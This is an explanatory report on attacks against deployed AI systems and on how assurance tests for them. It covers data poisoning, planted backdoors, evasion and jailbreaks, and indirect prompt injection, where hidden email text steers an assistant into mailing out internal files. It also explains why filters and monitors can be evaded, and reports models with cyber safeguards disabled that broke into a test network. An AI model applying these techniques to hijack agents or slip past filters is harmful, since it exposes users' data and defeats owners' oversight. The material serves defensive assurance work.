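# Attacks on deployed AI systems and how assurance programmes test for them

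## What assurance of an AI system is, and how gaps in it help an attacker

Assurance of an AI system is the work of producing and checking evidence that the system meets stated claims about its behaviour, security and safety. The term comes from accountancy, and people in cyber security and quality management later borrowed it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. This means collecting data on how the system performs, judging the data against a benchmark or a legal requirement, and reporting the result to the people who must decide whether to rely on it. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines assurance by its result, as "grounds for justified confidence" that a system meets, or will meet, a claim about its security or privacy. It adapted this wording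 from a 2019 international standard.

One definition describes an activity and the other describes what that activity should produce. Under both, much depends on how specific the claim is. "This product is secure" is almost too vague to check, but a person could try in an afternoon to refute the claim that "no outside sender can cause this product to mail an internal file to an outside address."

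Security is a property of the system itself, so a system can be secure without anyone having gathered evidence of it, or insecure despite extensive test results. Attackers never see this evidence, but gaps in it still help them, because the owner uses it to decide what to connect the system to, whom to trust and when to stop looking for faults.

Testing is only one source of the evidence for assurance. NIST's glossary defines the related term *system assurance* as justified confidence that a system works as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities at any time in its life cycle, which no finite set of tests could show. The UK government also lists risk assessment, bias audits, compliance audits and formal verification, which often means a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a specification. It treats the security of data and systems as a baseline requirement for these techniques.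 The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* separates evidence about how the developers worked from evidence about the product. A large system needs an assurance case, a structured argument that combines both kinds of evidence. Adversarial testing, in which the tester tries to make the system fail, supplies evidence that ordinary testing tends to miss. It is usually called red teaming when people or programs act as attackers.

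### An email assistant and its attackers

A hypothetical company gives its staff an email assistant of an ordinary kind. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. The company rents the model from a supplier. The assistant can read incoming mail, search the company's internal files and send messages. When a sales manager asks it to deal with the morning's enquiries, it opens each one, looks up the price list, writes a reply and sends it. Because it takes actions through tools, it counts as an agent.

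Its attack surface consists of all the places where an attacker can put something into it or get something out of it.

| Place | Who can reach it | What can pass through |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail and attachments | Anyone who knows an employee's address | Text, including text that a human reader would not see |
| Internal files | Staff, contractors, and anyone whose document a colleague saves | Passages that the search tool hands to the model |
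| Requests to the assistant | Any employee, or a thief with an employee's password | Direct instructions |
| The model | The supplier, and whoever wrote the supplier's training data | Corrupted data, altered parameters, updates |
| Connecting software | Developers of the mail and search tools | Ordinary programming faults, malicious components |
| Outgoing messages and links | Whoever receives them | File contents, personal data, false statements |

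An ordinary mail program also accepts text from strangers, as in the top row, but it only displays the text, while the assistant may act on it.

Nobody can defend every row against everyone, and a threat model narrows the job. It is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can afford. For the assistant, one might read:

- The attacker wants the contents of internal files, such as a draft contract. Failing that, a message in an employee's name with false bank details would do.
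- The attacker knows that the company uses an assistant and can guess which product. They have not seen its hidden instructions or the model's parameters, though they can buy the same product and practise on it.
- The attacker can reach any inbox in the company, as often as they like, and has no account on its systems.
- The attacker can afford some weeks of work, a few thousand messages and a few hundred dollars.

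The claim about outside senders and internal files now specifies an attacker, so a tester knows whom to imitate. The statement doesn't cover a dishonest employee, who can type requests straight into the assistant, or a compromised supplier, who can change the model. Each needs a separate threat model, and the company can learn very little about either from evidence about the outside sender.

Attacks on AI systems differ from attacks that people carry out with AI, such as using a model to write fraudulent mail or break into a network, but AI can also lower the cost of attacking an AI system. According to the UK AI Security Institute's report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off broke into a simulated, hardened company network in every completed run. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in model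 usage, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). A threat model that assumes only rich attackers can carry out skilled, persistent intrusions is therefore out of date.

### How NIST sorts the attacks

The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025) provides a shared vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. It classifies an attack by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

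The type is either predictive or generative. A predictive system, such as an image classifier or a spam filter, returns a label or a number. A generative system, such as the email assistant, produces new content like text or images. The stage is either training, when the model learns, or deployment, when people use it.

Attackers' goals follow the traditional divisions of computer security. An attacker may want to stop others from using the system (an availability breakdown), make it produce what the attacker chooses (an integrity violation), or obtain confidential information (a privacy compromise). For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse enablement, in which the attacker wants to get around restrictions the owner has placed on the system's use.

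In practice, the most important dimension of an attack is the attacker's access to the system. An attacker targeting a predictive system may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at deployment or the source code, or may only be able to send queries and read the answers. Some attackers can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels. With generative systems, an attacker may also have resource control, which is the ability to change documents, web pages or other material that the system will read while it runs.

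Attackers differ in how much they know about a system. In a white-box attack they know everything about the model and its training, in a black-box attack they know little or nothing and work through the normal interface, and gray-box attacks fall in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it to see how a system holds up against the most capable attackers, including those who know which defences are in place and adapt to them.

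Each class of attack needs particular kinds of access, so a company can use the taxonomy to see which classes a given person could attempt. The outside sender in the threat model has resource control, because the assistant reads mail that the sender wrote. An employee has query access, and the supplier has control of the model. If the company removes a kind of access, it also prevents the attacks that depend on it.

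The scheme has limits as a checklist. Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. They leave stolen passwords and unpatched servers to older taxonomies, although an intruder can also read a company's files through an unpatched server. They give agents only two paragraphs, noting that security research on agents was then at an early stage.

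### Attacks on training

Poisoning is interference with a model during training. In *data poisoning*, the attacker inserts or alters some of the training examples. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to label skin photographs as harmless or suspicious, and takes some of the photographs from the web. In *availability poisoning*, an attacker plants enough mislabelled photographs to make the classifier less accurate overall, which usually shows in the standard accuracy figures. *Targeted poisoning* changes the classifier's answer for only a few chosen photographs, so overall accuracy may hardly change. In *clean-label poisoning*, the attacker cannot control the labels and must do the damage through the photographs alone.

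A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an attacker might add a small blue square to some training photographs and label those photographs harmless. The trained classifier then labels any photograph with a blue square harmless and handles the others correctly. The attack usually requires access during both training and use, because someone has to plant the trigger and later present it to the system.

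In *model poisoning*, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly rather than the data. This is mainly a danger where a model passes between organisations, as the assistant's does. A malicious supplier could sell the company a model that answers mail normally until a message contains a certain phrase. An attack through a bought-in model, dataset or software component is called a *supply-chain attack*.

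### Attacks on a system in use

*Evasion* means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it, without changing the model or its training data. For example, an attacker changes the pixels in a photograph of a suspicious patch of skin so slightly that a doctor sees no difference, but the classifier returns "harmless". An *energy-latency attack* also works through inputs, but the attacker aims to make the system use far more computing power and time than it should, until other users find it slow or unavailable.

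Most forms of privacy attack on predictive systems require only the ability to send queries. In *data reconstruction* the attacker recovers part of an individual's record, such as a patient's photograph. In *membership inference* the attacker learns whether a given record was in the training data. If the hospital trained its classifier on patients with a rare disease, membership reveals the diagnosis. In *property inference* the attacker learns a fact about the whole training set, such as the share of patients who belonged to one ethnic group.

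*Model extraction* means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. A rival could send the hospital's classifier many photographs, record its answers and train an imitation on them. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is often a step towards another attack, because someone who holds a close copy can study it with white-box methods and then attack the original.

Generative systems can be attacked through language. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the user. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, an employee might coax the assistant into writing a threatening letter. *Direct prompt injection* gets the model to disregard instructions that the application's designer placed ahead of the user's input. An employee might, for instance, word a request so that the assistant ignores the company's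 rule against mailing payroll files. *Prompt extraction* gets the model to reveal those hidden instructions. *Training data extraction* gets it to reproduce text it memorised during training, sometimes including names and telephone numbers.

An attacker who can train the model further can also use *fine-tuning circumvention*. Fine-tuning is additional training that adapts a finished model to a task, and a small amount of it on suitable examples can remove the model's tendency to refuse. The attacker needs access to the model's parameters or to a fine-tuning service. The outside sender lacks this access, but the company's own developers may well have it.

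The class of attack that matters most for the assistant is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an AI system reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them against its user's wishes. The attacker needs no direct access to the assistant. They send a message, the assistant opens it, and the model treats part of the text as an instruction, because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Vassilev and colleagues describe several outcomes for a model inside an email program. It might forward chosen messages to the attacker, or send copies of the malicious message to everyone in the user's contact list, so that the message spreads like a computer worm. An injected instruction can also attack availability by setting the model a long, pointless task before it answers. In most of these cases, the victim is the user.

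### Five ways in which weak assurance leaves an opening

The company will very likely have tested its assistant before giving it to staff. The attacker benefits from some difference between what the tests covered and what the company came to believe.

Tests may cover only the inputs that the developers expected. If the company runs the assistant on ten thousand old messages and finds no improper disclosure, it has good evidence that disclosure is rare across the mail it normally receives. But an attacker needs only one message that makes the assistant disclose a file, and such a message can exist even if the disclosure rate for normal mail is one in a million. Ordinary customers do not write messages designed to extract contracts, so a sample of their mail provides almost no evidence about whether an attacker could write one that works. Improving the average result may even make the system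 more vulnerable, since Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse under attack.

Repetition also helps an attacker, because language models vary in their answers and a malicious message that fails once may work later. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 200, this is about 87%. A single failed attempt in testing is therefore weak evidence that the system would resist an attacker who can send the message 200 times.

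Sometimes someone tests the model but nobody tests the complete system. The supplier may have shown that the model refuses to write malicious software when a user asks for it. But the assistant combines the model with a mailbox, a search tool and permission to send, and the supplier never saw that combination. Some leaks occur only in the complete system. For example, the model's reply might contain a link to a picture whose web address includes text from a confidential file. Someone examining the model alone would see an odd line of output, but in the complete system the employee's mail program fetches the picture automatically and sends the confidential text to whoever owns the address. Based on studies of real vulnerabilities in machine learning, Vassilev and colleagues recommend looking at the full attack surface, from data and model suppliers to software, networks and storage.

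An evaluation measures a model's vulnerabilities at one moment, and later changes to the system can make the result outdated without anyone in the company noticing. The supplier might replace the model with a newer version, or the IT department might add a tool for approving invoices to an assistant that was tested without one. An engineer might also save money by switching to a quantized copy of the model, which stores the parameters at lower precision. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a model looked benign at full precision but became harmful once quantized, so approval of the original does not carry over to the copy. A newly published kind of attack can also make the result outdated, even if the assistant hasn't changed. The obvious remedy is to keep testing after deployment, which makes assurance an ongoing expense.

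Accepting a supplier's claim unchecked is perhaps the easiest gap to fall into, since checking is hard. The company cannot read a model's parameters as a programmer reads open-source code. Vassilev and colleagues note that a backdoor planted before the sale can survive both the company's own fine-tuning and further safety training, so adapting the model to the company's mail would not necessarily remove it. Claims about defences deserve particular suspicion, because people who propose a defence often test it less hard than an opponent would, and many defences have looked very strong until somebody tried an unforeseen type of attack. If a brochure describes the assistant's model as resistant to prompt injection, the company can at least ask which attacks the supplier tried, how many times, against which version and with which tools connected. If the supplier cannot answer, the company has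 no evidence for the claim until it runs its own tests.

Finally, the assistant may have more permissions than the test evidence justifies. For example, the tests may justify letting it draft replies to customers. Pleased with the drafts, the company then lets it send them to any address without approval and search every folder, including payroll and legal, though no test result supports either permission. Every permission helps the outside sender, who can use it through an injected instruction.

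The company can narrow this gap, unlike the others, without learning anything new about the model. Current defences do not stop every injection, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers may assume some will succeed and plan for it. They mention using several models with different permissions, or letting a model deal with untrusted material only through a narrow, well-defined interface. In the company's case, the model that reads outside mail might have no access to files, and a second model that can search files might receive only a short structured request, such as a product number. Replies to addresses outside the current conversation could wait for an employee's approval. These measures would make the system less convenient to use. They would also leave some residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the defences are in place and that someone must decide to accept. For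 example, a clever message could still put a wrong price into a reply, and an employee with sixty drafts to approve might miss it.

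## What theory says can and cannot be guaranteed

No number of failed attacks can show that the email assistant is safe, but a mathematical proof can rule out every attack of a given kind at once if someone can state precisely what the system does and what the attacker may do. Researchers have proved a few such guarantees for AI systems, and several theorems showing that certain guarantees are impossible. Both kinds of result depend heavily on their assumptions, and some of the impossibility theorems cover much less than their papers' titles suggest.

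### Robustness as a worst-case condition

Developers normally train a classifier to make few mistakes on average. Robustness is a stricter requirement because the answer must stay right for every change that the attacker may make to the input. The hospital's skin classifier is not robust if it fails on even one in a million slightly altered copies of a photograph, however high its average accuracy.

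Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this condition into a training objective:

minimise over θ: E [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label.
- E is the average over pairs (x, y) drawn from D, the distribution of cases that the classifier will meet.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
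- δ is the attacker's change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all those that shift no pixel by more than a small fixed amount.
- L is the loss, a number that is large when the model gets x + δ badly wrong.

For each photograph, the attacker picks the permitted change that does the most damage, and the developer picks the parameters that keep the average of these worst cases low. Without the inner maximum, this is ordinary training. The set S of permitted changes is a small threat model in mathematical form, and the objective gives no protection against changes outside it.

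If the developer could push this loss close to zero, almost no permitted change would fool the model, but nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the loss and moves it back into S whenever it leaves. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and kept reaching similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs. These test results were striking in 2017, but they don't guarantee robustness, since a better search might find a change that theirs missed.

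### A certificate from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives an actual proof, at the price of changing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier and build a new one around it:

1. Make many copies of the photograph and add fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
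2. Run each copy through the base classifier and count the answers.
3. Return the commonest answer. Call its probability on a noisy copy pA, and the runner-up's probability pB.
4. Compute the radius R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The theorem guarantees that the smoothed answer stays the same if the length of the attacker's change is below R. Length here means the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value.

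If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. For scale, a change of length 1.0 could move one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum, or shift a thousand pixel values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

The proof works because the attacker's change shifts the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the shifted cloud overlaps the old one and the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues found the base classifier that would lose the most votes among all those with the given pA and pB, and showed that even this one keeps its majority up to R. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from those two probabilities alone. The proof doesn't depend on the base classifier's internals, so it works for networks of any size.

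In practice, pA has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading answer and 100,000 more to put a lower bound on pA, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. The program abstained if the bound was not above one half. Certifying one picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, took 110 seconds. The method certified correct answers for 49% of the test pictures at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which also destroys detail, so ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44% across those settings.

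Many attacks fall outside the certificate. Rotating the photograph or putting a sticker on the skin usually changes the image by much more than the certificate allows. Poisoned training data can make the classifier confidently wrong, and the certificate would then guarantee that small changes to the image don't correct the answer. An attacker can also push the vote towards a tie, so that the program abstains. Membership inference and model extraction don't require an altered input. This kind of guarantee hardly makes sense for the email assistant, because the outside sender writes the whole message and there is no original to compare it with.

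### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Suppose the hospital pays a dishonest supplier to train its classifier. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that the supplier can keep control of the classifier's answers in a way that no feasible amount of testing would reveal. The supplier builds in a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check without the key. To change a diagnosis, the supplier alters the photograph very slightly so that it carries a valid signature, and the classifier then returns the answer the supplier wants. For anyone without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one photograph on which the doctored and honest classifiers differ, so the hospital's accuracy tests give the same results for both.

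An inspector who can read a model's parameters might notice a signature check. But Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for two simple kinds of model, a supplier can plant a backdoor that this inspection would also miss. The supplier runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method starts from. Distinguishing the resulting model from an honestly trained one would require solving problems that cryptographers and statisticians believe to be intractable.

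The possibility of undetectable backdoors undermines any attempt to certify robustness by inspecting a finished model. If a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers and somebody had an undetectable backdoor for it, they could produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial version, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one.

The cryptographic assumptions are mainstream, so they aren't the weak point. The result for signature checks applies to any classifier that the customer can only query, so queries alone can't clear a supplier the customer distrusts. The result for readable parameters is much narrower. It covers only networks with a single hidden layer and one method based on random features, so it isn't a theorem about current language models.

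The remaining defences don't involve finding the backdoor. The hospital could supply the random numbers itself and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier trained the model as agreed. Such proofs take considerably more computation than the training, and they don't help when the supplier also designs the training method. The hospital could also train the model further, but the signature backdoor can survive this. Randomised smoothing's theorem holds for any base classifier, including one with a backdoor, so a hospital that adds its own noise gets a valid certificate against triggers smaller than R. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence of this type and warned that a supplier who expects it can use larger triggers.

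Someone who can only poison training data has less power than a supplier. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers whose secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training succeeds, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with full access to the model and an equally large labelled sample can learn it by running the same procedure. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the model. Consistent with the theorem, Kaneko's experiments on four language models found that attacker and defender both succeeded on an easy secret rule and both failed on a cryptographic one.

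Kaneko's theorem shows that poisoned labels cannot use cryptography to hide a rule from a defender who has a representative labelled sample of triggers. Defenders rarely have such a sample, and they must still find out whether there is a rule to look for.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Many companies put a filter in front of a model, usually a smaller and cheaper program that reads each prompt and blocks the suspicious ones. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no such filter can work. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can seal quickly but nobody can open without a long computation. An innocent prompt can be worded in a great many ways, and the attacker picks a wording that encodes a puzzle containing a harmful request. The model has time to open the puzzle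 and comply, but a filter that runs significantly faster than the model can't open it, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem requires that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide such a puzzle, and that the filter has less computing power than the model and no access to its internals. It does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, but someone would then have to establish that the filter itself is trustworthy. Ball and colleagues also proved a result about filters on a model's answers, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. That result defines harm as whatever a hypothetical judge declares harmful, and the filter has no access to the judge.

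The larger reservation is that the theorem shows only that a model of this kind can exist. Ball and colleagues concede that their model behaves in a contrived way, but answer that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network through a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. The warning is fair, but an ordinary model would still need to have learned to solve puzzles hidden in people's word choices. For the email assistant, a filter that uses little compute may stop a large share of attacks, though only testing can measure how large. Such a filter cannot by itself support a claim that no harmful prompt gets through.

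Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Defense Trilemma* that no program that rewrites prompts before the model sees them can simultaneously be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every result safe. The core of their argument uses a smooth path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one. The program leaves every prompt on the safe side unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave the prompt exactly on the border unchanged.

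Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, so the mathematics isn't in doubt, but its relevance to real filters is. A prompt on the border is only just over the limit, and a cautious company could set the limit lower. To get results that are strictly unsafe, they must also assume that harm rises steeply beyond the border. Real prompts are also strings of separate symbols, and a filter that blocks some and passes others isn't continuous. They themselves exclude blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, retraining, output filters and human review, which together cover most of what a company would use.

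### Why instructions and data have no enforced boundary

A language model needs protection from the text it reads because of how it processes that text. Before the email assistant's model runs, the software joins the designer's rules, the manager's request and the stranger's email into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses a single table to convert each token into a list of numbers, so "send" gets the same numbers whether the manager or the stranger wrote it. In the layers that follow, each position in the sequence draws in information from other positions, in proportions that the model learned during training. Nothing in this calculation prevents the stranger's words from influencing the decision to call a tool.

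Software can put markers around an email, and training can teach the model to treat the text between them as untrusted. The model then tends to do so, often strongly, but nothing enforces the separation between trusted and untrusted text.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) tried to turn this observation into a theorem in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. Suppose a detector sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate any detector can reach is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions don't overlap. With TV = 0.98, the best detector still errs 1% of the time, and an attacker can search for messages whose representations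 fall in the overlap.

The overlap is certain for single tokens, because instructions and emails share a vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume but don't prove that the later representations, which carry context, also overlap. They also set a strict standard of security, which requires the model to make the same decisions however someone encodes the same meaning. A model could fail that standard without doing anything harmful. The paper explains well why current designs come with no guarantee, but it does not prove that an attacker can hijack every model.

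Pant and colleagues compare the problem to one in older computers, which kept programs and data in the same memory, so attackers could write data that the machine then ran as code. Engineers took about three decades to contain it with layered measures, including hardware that prevents code from running in memory set aside for data. *ResumeShield* (2026) lists several comparable measures that researchers have tried inside language models, including delimiter tokens reserved for the system's designer, training that rewards ignoring injected instructions, and a privilege level written into the numbers that represent each token. All of these require access to the model's training or structure, which a company that rents its model doesn't have.

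### Moving the guarantee outside the model

A company in that position can still limit the damage a misbehaving model can do. Rescorla describes this as the best current practice in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026). In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a design that builds on the idea of dividing the work between two models by adding a conventional program between them and the tools.

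A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted material and can return values, but cannot call tools. Every value carries labels that record where it came from and who may see it. Each tool call must pass a policy check on those labels before it runs (Tallam and Miller, 2025, *Operationalizing CaMeL*).

Suppose the sales manager asks the email assistant to answer the morning's enquiries with current prices. The privileged model sees this request but none of the mail. It plans to fetch the messages and, for each one, ask the quarantined model which product the customer wants, look up the price and send it to the customer in a standard reply. One message contains hidden text telling the assistant to find the draft contract and mail it to an outside address. Even if this text completely fools the quarantined model, the model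 can only return something in place of a product name. If it returns "draft contract", the lookup will find no such product, and no step of the plan searches the contracts folder.

The labels matter when the plan does include a search. If the manager asks for replies that draw on internal files, a hidden instruction might steer the search towards the contract. The contract's text would be labelled staff-only, so the policy check would block it from being sent outside.

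If everything works as designed, no incoming email can add a step to the plan, and no text labelled as internal can reach an outside address. This guarantee depends on an honest request from the manager, correct labels and policies, and a program that tracks the labels without gaps. It doesn't ensure that what the assistant writes is true. An email can still cause the assistant to quote the wrong product, or plant a false sentence in a summary that the manager then believes.

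CaMeL's restrictions make an assistant much less useful. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL by default refuses any tool call that uses untrusted data. A customer's address counts as untrusted because it comes from the customer's own email, so the assistant's drafts would go unsent until somebody approved them or wrote an exception into the policy. A request such as "do what the customer asks in the attached letter" is even harder to handle, since nobody can plan it without reading the letter. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections. When Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, it completed 37.5% of runs with its policy checks on and roughly 70% with them off. The estimate is rough because there were only 16 tasks, but the drop was similar with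 both language models they tried.

### Theorems about agents in 2026

CaMeL was published without a proof that its label tracking is sound, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in the tracking. In one, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the variable never runs, so the variable never gets the "secret" label, even though its value reveals that the balance is high.

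Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved that secret data in it cannot influence public output, except through whether the program finishes. The theorem, also checked in Lean, holds for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running.

LLMbda also has a controlled way to relax its rules, called endorsement, which lets a program treat an untrusted value as trusted. The email assistant might let the quarantined model sort each message into one of eight categories and endorse the result. The sender could then influence the choice of category, which is three bits of information, but could not insert any text. The proof that secrets stay secret still holds when a program uses endorsement. With enforcement on, an agent written in LLMbda and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 completed 75% of the banking runs.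 Endorsement does let some attacks through. Only two succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task in which the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified. No labelling scheme can prevent such an attack, because the request itself lets whoever controls the file choose the payment.

A rule that nothing sent outside may depend on internal data would be too strict for a sales assistant, whose job is to give out prices. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, therefore compares the agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys an injected instruction. A disclosure counts as a leak only if it reveals a difference in the internal data that no message could have made the twin reveal. Dongol proved that an agent is secure in this sense if a trusted monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an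 injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof holds for any plan fixed in advance, provided that each injection triggers single tool calls and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys.

Under this rule, the email assistant could summarise the morning's mail but not answer it. Dongol points out that the definition doesn't capture this loss, because the twin loses the same tools, and that a monitor which refuses everything trivially satisfies it. Oddly, the definition also allows some leaks. If the normal task lets a stranger guess a code and learn whether the guess was right, an injection that mails out the entire code doesn't count as a leak, because for any two codes, some guess could have told them apart.

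A company could give the assistant its Send tool back by requiring human approval, but Dongol's analysis shows that this is easy to get wrong. If the manager's click approves the next send, whatever it contains, an injected instruction can use up that approval to send a secret, and the real reply is never sent. The approval has to apply only to an exact recipient and text. Even then, an attacker who can time the replies may learn whether a secret matches the approved text.

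These results don't cover the usual kind of agent, in which the model chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the last one, because such an agent has no fixed plan to compare against. Where there is a plan, the guarantee holds only if the company meets certain conditions in its own installation. Every tool call must go through the monitor, the attacker must not be able to see refusals, and displaying a reply must not fetch an image from an outside address. If the design relies on fresh sessions, the model must also keep nothing from one session to the next. A tester can check conditions like these with ordinary software security methods, which takes far less work than trying every email a stranger might write.

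## Laboratory and road tests of systems that classify and perceive

Most systems in use have no certificate of robustness, so testers have to attack them to learn how well they resist attack. Such an experiment can show that a weakness exists for a given target, attacker and number of trials, but not how often anyone would exploit it, because the experimenters had already decided to attack.

### Stickers on a stop sign

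By 2017, researchers could fool an image classifier by changing the pixels of a digital picture. Real road signs are harder to attack because the camera's distance and angle vary, faint alterations are lost in printing, and the attacker cannot control the sign's background. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) searched for a single pattern that would fool the classifier across many photographs of the same sign. They confined it to patches that looked like graffiti and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce.

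The researchers attacked two sign classifiers that they had built themselves, using full knowledge of both. The first classified 91% of ordinary test images correctly. When they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, it classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 combinations of distance and angle that they tried, and in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 mph. The second classifier output the attacker's chosen label from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames. Those frames came from only two recordings, and frames from one drive resemble each other, so the drive-by figure is based on less evidence than it seems to be.

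Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every picture to the sign by hand. When they used a rougher, partly random crop, the stickers produced the chosen answer about 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second. A car has to find the sign itself, using a detector, a program that finds objects in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not work on the detectors of the time, but Eykholt's group soon adapted the method to one popular detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs, made without access to the internals of a commercial car's recognition system, had consistently fooled it.

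### Defences that only confused the attack

Researchers were publishing defences for image classifiers, usually with test results showing that strong attacks failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine of them in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. All nine came from papers at one leading conference that year, and all were said, without formal proof, to withstand an attacker who knows everything about the model.

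Most attacks on classifiers, including the search by Mądry and colleagues, follow the gradient towards changes that raise the model's error. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the model's errors in place. Some inserted a step that has no usable gradient, some added randomness, and others made the computation so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Standard attacks then failed, and the developers mistook that failure for robustness.

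Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. When computing the gradient, they replaced steps that blocked it with a smooth approximation. They averaged over the randomness in defences that used it, and rewrote the problem to avoid long chains of computation. They kept to the limits each paper had set for its attacker. Six of the seven defences, tested on their own, had accuracy of 9% or less under attack. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55% accuracy. The remaining two defences trained the model on attacked images, and one of these, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy.

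Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms that a tester can check for. If an attacker who knows nothing about the model does better than one who knows everything, the better-informed attack isn't working properly. An attack is also not working properly if accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit, because the attacker could replace the whole picture.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

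Researchers now usually compare defended classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value.

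*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 models on the leaderboard, none newer than 2024. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, keeps 75.28% accuracy when the attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Mądry's method kept about 47% under practically the same limit. This is real progress, but the best model still misclassifies about one picture in four under attack. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, the 30 listed models average 46.69% accuracy, even though the attacker may change each value by only half as much.

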